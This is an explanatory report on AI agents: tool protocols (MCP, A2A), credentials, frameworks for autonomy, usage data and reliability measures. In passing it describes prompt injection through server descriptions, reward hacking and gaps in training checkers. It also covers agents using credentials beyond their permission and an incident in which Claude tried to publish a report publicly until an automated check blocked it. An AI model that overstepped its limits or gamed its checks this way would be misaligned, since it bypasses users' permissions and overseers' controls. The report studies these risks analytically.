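The current version, from July 2026, also lets a server pause a call to get input from the user. In step 7 of the example, the server replies that it needs confirmation, and the harness asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase says in the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that it expects to use this before its tools run a query that would delete data.

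MCP has spread widely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's directory. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, provides better evidence of real use. It says in the July release notes that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service.

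A shared standard also makes it easy to combine tools from companies that know nothing about each other. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the same agent gets a tool that posts to the web. Every server's descriptions and results also go into the prompt, so each new connection lets another outsider write part of what the model reads, which attackers can exploit.

MCP connects an agent to an application. A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent can read the card and send that agent a task. Researchers designed languages for communication between agents in the 1990s, but those required both sides to agree on a formal vocabulary beforehand, whereas language models can work from a description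 in plain English.

How much companies use A2A is less clear. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after both A2A and MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it in November. Rijo's count is more informative because a company can back a standard without using it much, though 22 firms is a small group.

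### Memory and delegation

The numbers inside a model do not normally change while it works, so anything it needs from an earlier step has to be in the prompt when it runs again. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it.

Codex deals with this by compaction. Once the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter version, and the agent continues from there. At first, users had to start compaction by hand, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now does it automatically, and part of the shortened version is encrypted, so users can't read it. Any compaction loses some information. If the train example were one small part of planning a week's travel, and the shortened record left out that the agent had already exchanged ticket QX7, the model might try to exchange it again.

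Files are safer for details like that. An agent can write its progress to a file, read it back after compaction, and save a working program to run again later. Applications can hold information too. An MCP server that manages a shopping basket returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3` when it creates the basket, and the model includes that identifier in every later call. The server keeps the contents, so the record needs only the short identifier. If the basket has expired, the server returns an error and the model can create another.

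Another way to save space is to give part of the job to a second agent, which has its own record and returns only its answer. The data company Eon describes a working system of this kind in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. A main agent picks a specialist for each question, passes the question on and puts the reply together. About twenty specialists run inside the same service. Three others had to run elsewhere, and Eon connected those through A2A. One of the three held live-system passwords that the main agent did not need.

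The main agent treats an outside specialist as another tool. Eon's software generates the tool from the specialist's agent card, so a customer can add an agent by pasting in a web address and a password. The specialist's description of itself helps determine when the main agent uses it. Eon distinguishes the two protocols, MCP and A2A, by which agent interprets the data. A database behind an MCP server returns rows, which the agent that requested them has to interpret. A specialist reached through A2A decides which tables to consult and what "active customer" means, then returns a finished answer. That is convenient, but the main agent has less to check the answer against, and Eon had to write its own extension to A2A to carry more information about where an answer came from.

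### Training a model to use tools

A language model can imitate the form of a tool call because its training text includes many programs, but it has more difficulty choosing when to make one.

Timo Schick and colleagues found a way to teach this without much human labelling in Toolformer (2023). They had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Take the sentence "45 of the 180 pupils, or 25%, cycle to school". A calculator call just before "25%" returns 0.25, and the next words become much more predictable. If *L*₁ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it sees the call and its result, and *L*₀ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, they kept the call when

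*L*₀ − *L*₁ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold they chose. They then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in. Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. But it learned each call separately, so it could not use the result of one tool as the input to another, as an agent must.

Developers now train models on whole tasks with reinforcement learning, the method Huang described in 2025. For the train example, they could build an imitation booking site and calendar, and write a program that checks both at the end of each attempt. The model attempts the same request, say, eight times. Suppose three attempts end with the meeting on Friday and one valid ticket, and score 1, while the other five score 0, for an average of 0.375. In a common version of the method, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average,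 which gives 0.625 for each success and −0.375 for each failure. The training program then changes the model's numbers so that the tokens the model wrote in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these weights. It skips the tool results, because the model didn't write them.

No one has to demonstrate the right steps, so the model can find methods that its developers did not think of. But the score applies to the whole attempt, so if a successful run included a pointless search, training makes that search more likely too. The score also covers only what the checking program inspects. If that program doesn't check Dana's inbox, an attempt that sends Dana five invitations scores as well as one that sends a single invitation.

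Agents seem to need specific training to choose between a tool and the screen. *Screenshots or Tools?* reports that *ToolCUA* used a large amount of reinforcement learning to teach this choice and reached 46.85% on the tasks of *OSWorld-MCP*. It also reports that simply adding tools to an agent trained on screens can make it perform worse. This is consistent with the finding that tools helped most models, since an agent that has only practised clicking may handle an unfamiliar tool badly. *Screenshots or Tools?* also investigates whether scoring a model on the final outcome is enough to move it away from the screen and towards a tool it already has. It may not be, because if the model never tries the tool, none of its attempts can show that the tool works better.

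### Where the authority comes from

The ticket exchange in step 8 goes through because the harness sends the railway the request with a credential showing that the user has allowed it. Without the credential, the same words from the model would have no effect.

On the web, this credential is usually an access token, which is a string of characters. After the user logs in and agrees to certain kinds of access, an authorization server issues a token for that access. The harness attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it each time. The Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer.

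A token's scopes are the kinds of action it permits. If the user's calendar token covers only reading, steps 1 and 2 succeed and step 6 fails, however well the model words the call. Under the draft authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, the server should reply with an error that names the missing scope, and the harness can then ask the user to approve a broader token. The rules also recommend that a harness request only the scopes its intended operations need, a principle known as least privilege.

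Scopes are fairly coarse, however. Permission to exchange tickets normally covers all of the user's tickets, and the railway cannot know that the user meant only Thursday's. Within the scope, the outcome depends on the text the model writes.

Delegation makes it harder to tell whose authority an agent is using. Eon found that A2A had no standard field for the identity of the person asking a question. Without it, a specialist agent answers using its own access, which may be wider than the person's, so an employee could learn things the company's rules bar them from seeing. Eon put the user's identity in another field of the message so that the specialist could look up data with that user's token. This worked because Eon controlled the software at both ends.

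An agent may also have more credentials than anyone meant to give it. MCP makes its authorization system optional, and servers that run on the user's computer use credentials stored there. Codex restricts what its `shell` tool can do, but Bolin notes that these restrictions do not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own. An agent that can run commands can often read files as well. If a programmer has left the password to a company's live database in one of those files, the agent can use it, even if the programmer has forgotten it is there.

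## What does it mean for an AI agent to act autonomously?

A coding agent that uses a forgotten password is doing something it is able to do but not allowed to do. Discussions of autonomous AI often run together what a system can do, what it may do, how much it does alone and whether it starts things itself. These are separate:

- Capability is what a system can do with its model and tools.
- Permission is what its owner or user allows it to do.
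- Autonomy is how much it does without a person choosing or approving each step.
- Initiative is whether it starts tasks, or sets goals, that no one gave it.

When Suleyman said in 2023 that Inflection was not working on autonomy, he was using the word in a sense that includes initiative. People who define autonomy differently can agree on everything a product does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

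Four examples show how the terms come apart.

| System | Capability | Permission | Autonomy | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches a boiler on and off | The same | Complete | None, since a person sets the temperature |
| Script that deletes old log files at 2 a.m. | Deletes any file its account can reach | Log files more than 30 days old | Complete, but a programmer fixed every step | None, since a programmer set the clock |
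| Coding agent left overnight to upgrade a library | Edits files, runs commands, installs software | One project folder | High or almost nil, depending on its settings | Low, since it picks the subtasks but not the task |
| Assistant that orders coffee unprompted | Finds and buys goods | Unclear | High | High |

A thermostat is completely autonomous, but nobody worries about it because it has only two actions and a fixed rule for choosing between them. A script that deletes files every night is a little more dangerous. If its programmer mistypes the folder name, it could delete the wrong files for a month, but the mistake would be the programmer's, and anyone who read the script could find it. A coding agent can't be checked this way because there is no script of its actions to read beforehand.

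The shopping assistant's permission is unclear because the user saved a card for purchases they would choose themselves, and may never have considered purchases the assistant would initiate. If the assistant instead asked, "You're nearly out of coffee. Shall I order some?", it would show as much initiative with very little autonomy. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) separates the two in a similar way. It compares five widely used coding agents and finds no public documentation that any of them weighs how much an interruption would disrupt the user, or has an explicit option to stay silent. An agent with initiative needs both to avoid pestering people.

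Permission and autonomy are the easiest pair to confuse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines them independently, so an agent may have permission to take part in an action but not to complete it alone. At one of the paper's levels, the agent proceeds only after a person approves, and at the next it acts alone within set bounds. The online shop's parcel agent can issue refunds of up to £50 alone but needs a person's approval for larger ones.

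### Three frameworks

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, were arguing against the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They declined to draw a line between agents and other software. Instead they listed four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how.
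- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues match autonomy most closely to directness of impact, and say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work within the factory and affect only the product. Underspecification explains why the coding agent differs from the 2 a.m. script, even though both run all night with nobody watching. But the framework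 has no scale, so it can't measure how agentic either of them is.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, supply scales. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science, drew out four properties and graded each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, which depends on both the size of the effect and where it happens. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals that an agent must split into many subgoals and balance. Generality is the range of tasks. They then profiled four systems:

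| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat AlphaGo and Claude alike, because they have the same grade for it, even though AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go.

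However, the efficacy scale fits software agents badly. It covers simulated environments, physical environments, and "mediated" ones, in which the system affects the outside world only through people. An agent that deletes a live customer database fits none of these, because it touches no physical object and needs no human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated group but note that it can also act more directly by sending requests to other programs. They accept that the weights may need adjusting.

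Their autonomy scale also mixes capability with supervision. Grade 3 describes a system that *can* do most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. If an agent is able to make those decisions but its owner won't let it, the scale doesn't make clear whether its grade should depend on what it can do or what it is allowed to do.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the user's role, which is operator at level 1, collaborator at level 2, consultant at level 3, approver at level 4 and observer at level 5. Engineers have long graded machines by how independently they operate, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces such scales back to one for remotely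 operated undersea equipment.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may run in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency but less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for advice.

### One coding agent at five levels

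Feng and colleagues describe a single research agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request each time, to show that autonomy can be a design choice. The table does the same for the overnight coding agent, which has to upgrade the library that handles a website's payments and fix whatever breaks. The last column gives a rough grade on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, based on how the agent is set up to work.

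| The person's role | How the work goes | Autonomy grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The programmer plans and makes the upgrade. The agent explains an error or suggests a line on request. | 1 |
| 2. Collaborator | They divide the broken files between them, and the programmer can take over the agent's share at any time. | 2 |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and edits, and asks which of two replacement functions the programmer prefers. | 3 |
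| 4. Approver | The agent makes such choices itself. It stops only when it lacks a password or is about to publish the change. | 3 or 4 |
| 5. Observer | The agent works until it finishes. The programmer can read the log or switch it off. | 4 |

The fifth row does not reach grade 5, which requires a system that can do all tasks without oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review that compares several such scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This claim is easier to defend on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where full autonomy covers every task, than on Feng and colleagues' scale, where a developer could reach the top level by removing every control except the off switch.

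Goal complexity and generality need not change from row to row, and they stay at 4 and 3 if the agent resembles Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Efficacy depends on the programmer's separate choice of which systems the agent can access. An agent running on a disposable copy of the website can at worst break the copy, but the same agent with access to the live payment system could stop customers from paying.

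Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has changed in this way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default settings asked for approval of every file write and every command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these interruptions: running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do, or switching off the permission prompts.

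In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A programmer who had never changed the settings would have found the agent much more autonomous on 15 August than on 13 August, with no change to the model.

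If autonomy depends on the harness, some of it should be visible in the harness's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring agents from that code without running them. Feng and colleagues think such inspection is a useful preliminary check but misses how the agent and its user interact.

Autonomy is only partly a design choice, because it also depends on the model. A developer can remove every approval step from an agent that loses its way after ten minutes, but the agent's work will still be unreliable after that point. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At the October rate,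 more than half of such tasks would still fail if left to run unattended. A model that often stops to ask questions also makes an agent less autonomous, because it leaves more decisions to the user.

Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's autonomy by the least help it needs to pass a test. The result therefore depends partly on capability. Two agents might need the same help, one because its developers made it ask and the other because it is not very good, and the test would place them at the same level.

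### How much autonomy agents have in use

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code and requests that other companies' software sends to Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a comparison from outside the company. It collects almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, and about 69% of the sessions are from Claude Code.

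| Claude Code in use | Anthropic, to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Longest turn in a thousand | Over 45 minutes, up from under 25 three months earlier | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | About 4.5% |
| Turns that end with the agent asking for clarification | More than users interrupt, on complex tasks | About 3% |

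Most turns are very short, and a few are long. Anthropic found that the long turns lengthened steadily, without jumping when a new model was released, which suggests that users' trust and the tasks they chose also played a part. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

The two sources disagree about who stops the work. Anthropic reported that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and described this as the model limiting its own autonomy. Baumann and colleagues found that agents stopped to ask far less often, and less often than users interrupted them. They also found that users sent corrections, rejections or reports of failure after the agent's turn had ended, following about 46% of prompts. The samples differ, and programmers who publish their logs are probably unusual, but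 these later figures don't depend on Anthropic's own reporting. The findings suggest that people do most of the steering, often only after the agent has finished.

In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Because experienced users also interrupt more, Anthropic infers that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

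By summer 2026, manual approval had become close to a formality. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which suggests many clicked without reading, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they seem to examine plans more closely than individual steps. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent that moves between levels of autonomy, draws on a survey in which developers did not want the same level of control over everything.

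Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' software outside Claude Code. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. The human involvement figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when there was none.

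These data have serious limits. They come from one company, a model classified them, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where tests make mistakes unusually easy to catch. Anthropic could not link its customers' calls into whole sessions, or always tell real work from safety tests. The turn lengths cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is at least nominally present. They leave out agents started by a timer, so the most autonomous use is the least well measured. Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity.

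Anthropic also concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compared the long turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. But as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure measures human working time, while a turn measures the agent's running time. If an agent did five hours' worth of human work in a forty-minute turn, there would be no gap between the autonomy it could handle and the autonomy it was given. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic earns more when people use its agents more.

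At the end of November, Ramp (2026), which provides companies with payment cards, concluded from spending data that people still direct and supervise most business use of AI. Its economists reasoned that agents working alone would not stop for the weekend. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports Ramp's finding that Sunday's share of the week's AI tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions.

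This is good evidence against large numbers of agents running around the clock. It is weaker evidence about autonomy within the working day, because the data don't distinguish an agent that someone starts in the morning and ignores until lunch from one that someone watches. Ramp's result is also compatible with heavy use. PPC Land's *agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as zapier traffic drops* reports that agents use nearly five times as many tokens as human users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Employees may well start most of that work themselves.

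### The objection that people set the goals

Some people object that software cannot be autonomous because, in moral philosophy, an autonomous person governs themselves by reasons of their own. The coding agent upgrades the payments library because a programmer told it to and a company trained it to follow such instructions. On this view, calling the agent autonomous is a mistake, and it helps companies that want to blame the software when something goes wrong.

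The objection is right about the philosophical sense of "autonomous", but the safety problem doesn't depend on that sense. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and the upload failed. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked it. The task was harmless, but the method Claude chose after the first one failed was dangerous, and it would have been just as dangerous if Claude had no goals of its own.

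Agents make many choices of this kind. In its June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions, which weakens the objection's premise, because an agent that decides what counts as finished has set part of the goal.

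Chan and colleagues compare the situation to employment. An employer sets the goal, and the employee works out how to reach it, often knowing things the employer does not. The employer does not choose every step but still bears some responsibility. They insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to software, and point out that courts can hold employers liable for negligent hiring.

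If what matters is how an agent chooses to carry out a task, running time is a poor measure of risk. An agent may spend 45 minutes running tests on a disposable copy of a website without making any choice that could hurt anyone, while a single command can delete a live database in a second or two. Developers seem to recognize this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of people who work with coding agents, 66% of the answers about granting more autonomy mentioned reliability, and 59% asked for limits on the agent, a view of what it was doing or a way to undo its actions. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action", so the agent would have narrower permissions but more autonomy within them.

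## How reliable are AI agents on long tasks?

The longer an agent works without supervision, the more chances it has to make a mistake that nobody catches. The simplest calculation treats a task as *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs an error, it completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would complete about 90% of such tasks, and at 99.99%, about 99%.

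This is too gloomy about agents that repair their errors. When the travel assistant wrote 11 December in the wrong order, the booking system returned an error and the model's next call was correct. If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, each step leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the chance of completing the task becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99 and repairs a fraction *r* = 0.9 of its errors, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none would have the same chance.

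But an agent can repair only the errors it notices, and a bad plan is harder to notice than a rejected date. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a Princeton-led test from August 2026 in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews had listed many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two runs are very few, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging, but the logs do record agents failing to act on errors they had already identified.

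Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent is given 100 tasks of 100 steps each. It misreads its instructions on one task and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes on the other 99. It gets 99% of its steps right and completes 99% of its tasks. If each step independently had a 1% chance of error, it would complete only about 37% of them. Researchers therefore can't predict how an agent will do on long tasks from its success rate on single steps alone, and have to measure that directly.

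### Time horizons

The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Agents are typically several times faster than skilled people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It runs an agent six times on each task, and people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The current suite has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task usually had about four human attempts, but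 that METR lacked usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If *P* is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Each agent has its own fitted values of *α* and *β*. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half. Most of the horizons below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last is from METR's May 2026 update, and Marcus gives it as sixteen hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

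| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement |

The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To find where an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and it has almost run out of them. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. METR (2026) estimated in a March research note that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Nguyen and Fithian's October paper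 treats Mythos as the last point on the chart, so the stronger models released that autumn still had no published horizon.

The same proportional increase in time horizon also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

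Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. METR agrees that many uses need higher reliability. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If an agent really succeeds 99.5% of the time, two faulty tasks in a hundred would make its failure rate look four or five times higher.

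### A constant rate of failure

A mathematical model could fill this gap if it allowed researchers to calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. Suppose that for every minute of human working time in a task, the agent has the same chance of failing. This is the *p*ⁿ calculation with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

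*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀),

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it has an even chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon for any success rate *s*, set *S*(*t*) equal to *s* and solve for *t*:

*t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*s*).

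The 80% horizon is then about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (*T*₅₀), and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 times *T*₅₀. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

Ord's formula roughly matched the data he had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error. The formula fit Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures from December 2025 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, while the formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%. METR has since enlarged its task suite and corrected a fitting mistake, so the exact ratio may have changed.

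In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*κ*).

When *κ* (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's formula. When it is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the beginning will probably complete the rest. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best, and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this finding and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. The table shows how much the change matters for an imaginary agent with a 16-hour horizon, using illustrative figures rather than measurements of any model.

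| Success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon if *κ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The 50-second figure shouldn't be taken too seriously either. Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, each doing better for seven models, because nearly all the data lie in the middle, where the two almost coincide. They are far apart at the extremes. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". That seems right, so a company that needs 99% reliability has little choice but to test its own agent on its own tasks.

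The claim that failure rates fall during a task has a further problem. METR tries each task at only one length, so its curve compares different tasks, and a mixture of tasks with different failure rates can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 10% an hour on half of all tasks and 50% an hour on the other half. It will succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Read as one curve, these numbers imply a failure rate of 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though the rate never changes within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's type, however accurately measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the rate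 rises or falls.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries. It will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Researchers call the first measure pass@*k* and the second pass^*k*. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a particular task, they average

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for pass@*k*, and *p*^*k* for pass^*k*

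over all the tasks. Which one matters depends on the work. A programmer who can test eight attempts at a function and keep the best one cares about pass@8. A shop that handles the same kind of complaint for eight customers needs something closer to pass^8, because each customer gets one attempt.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service tasks. The agent has a written policy and tools for changing a database, and another language model plays the customer. A program then compares the final database with what it should contain. The paper also introduced pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all *k* tries. The best agents of the time, such as one that used GPT-4o, succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks, and in the retail version they succeeded in all eight tries on fewer than a quarter.

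Agents have improved enormously since then, but an agent that completes a task once may still fail when it tries again. Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's October 2026 analysis of METR's runs, which found that the ordinary 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. An ordinary horizon of 12 hours would shrink to about 5 hours if the agent had to succeed all four times.

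Repeated runs of the same task often end the same way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's calculation that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. This similarity narrows the gap between the horizon for one success and the horizon for four in a row. With a constant failure rate, the second horizon would be a quarter as long as the first, because four successes at one length are exactly as likely as one success at four times that length. The similarity also makes trying again less useful than it would be if the attempts were independent, but an owner who can find out which tasks an agent always completes can safely give it more of those.

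Zhao also used the repeated runs to test whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. If it did, succeeding twice at a one-hour task would be harder than succeeding once at a two-hour task, because the agent would be less likely to fail in the second hour of the long task than in the first hour of a new attempt. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, Zhao found that succeeding once at a longer task was harder than succeeding twice at one half as long. This could mean that errors build up during a task, or that long tasks are harder for an agent than their length in human hours implies. The result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and it disappears in METR's newer data when Zhao includes only tasks whose human times METR measured directly. The evidence does not show that an agent becomes safer to leave alone after it has worked for a while.

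### Whether reliability rises with ability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) assessed agents on more than whether they succeed or fail. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, and defined twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

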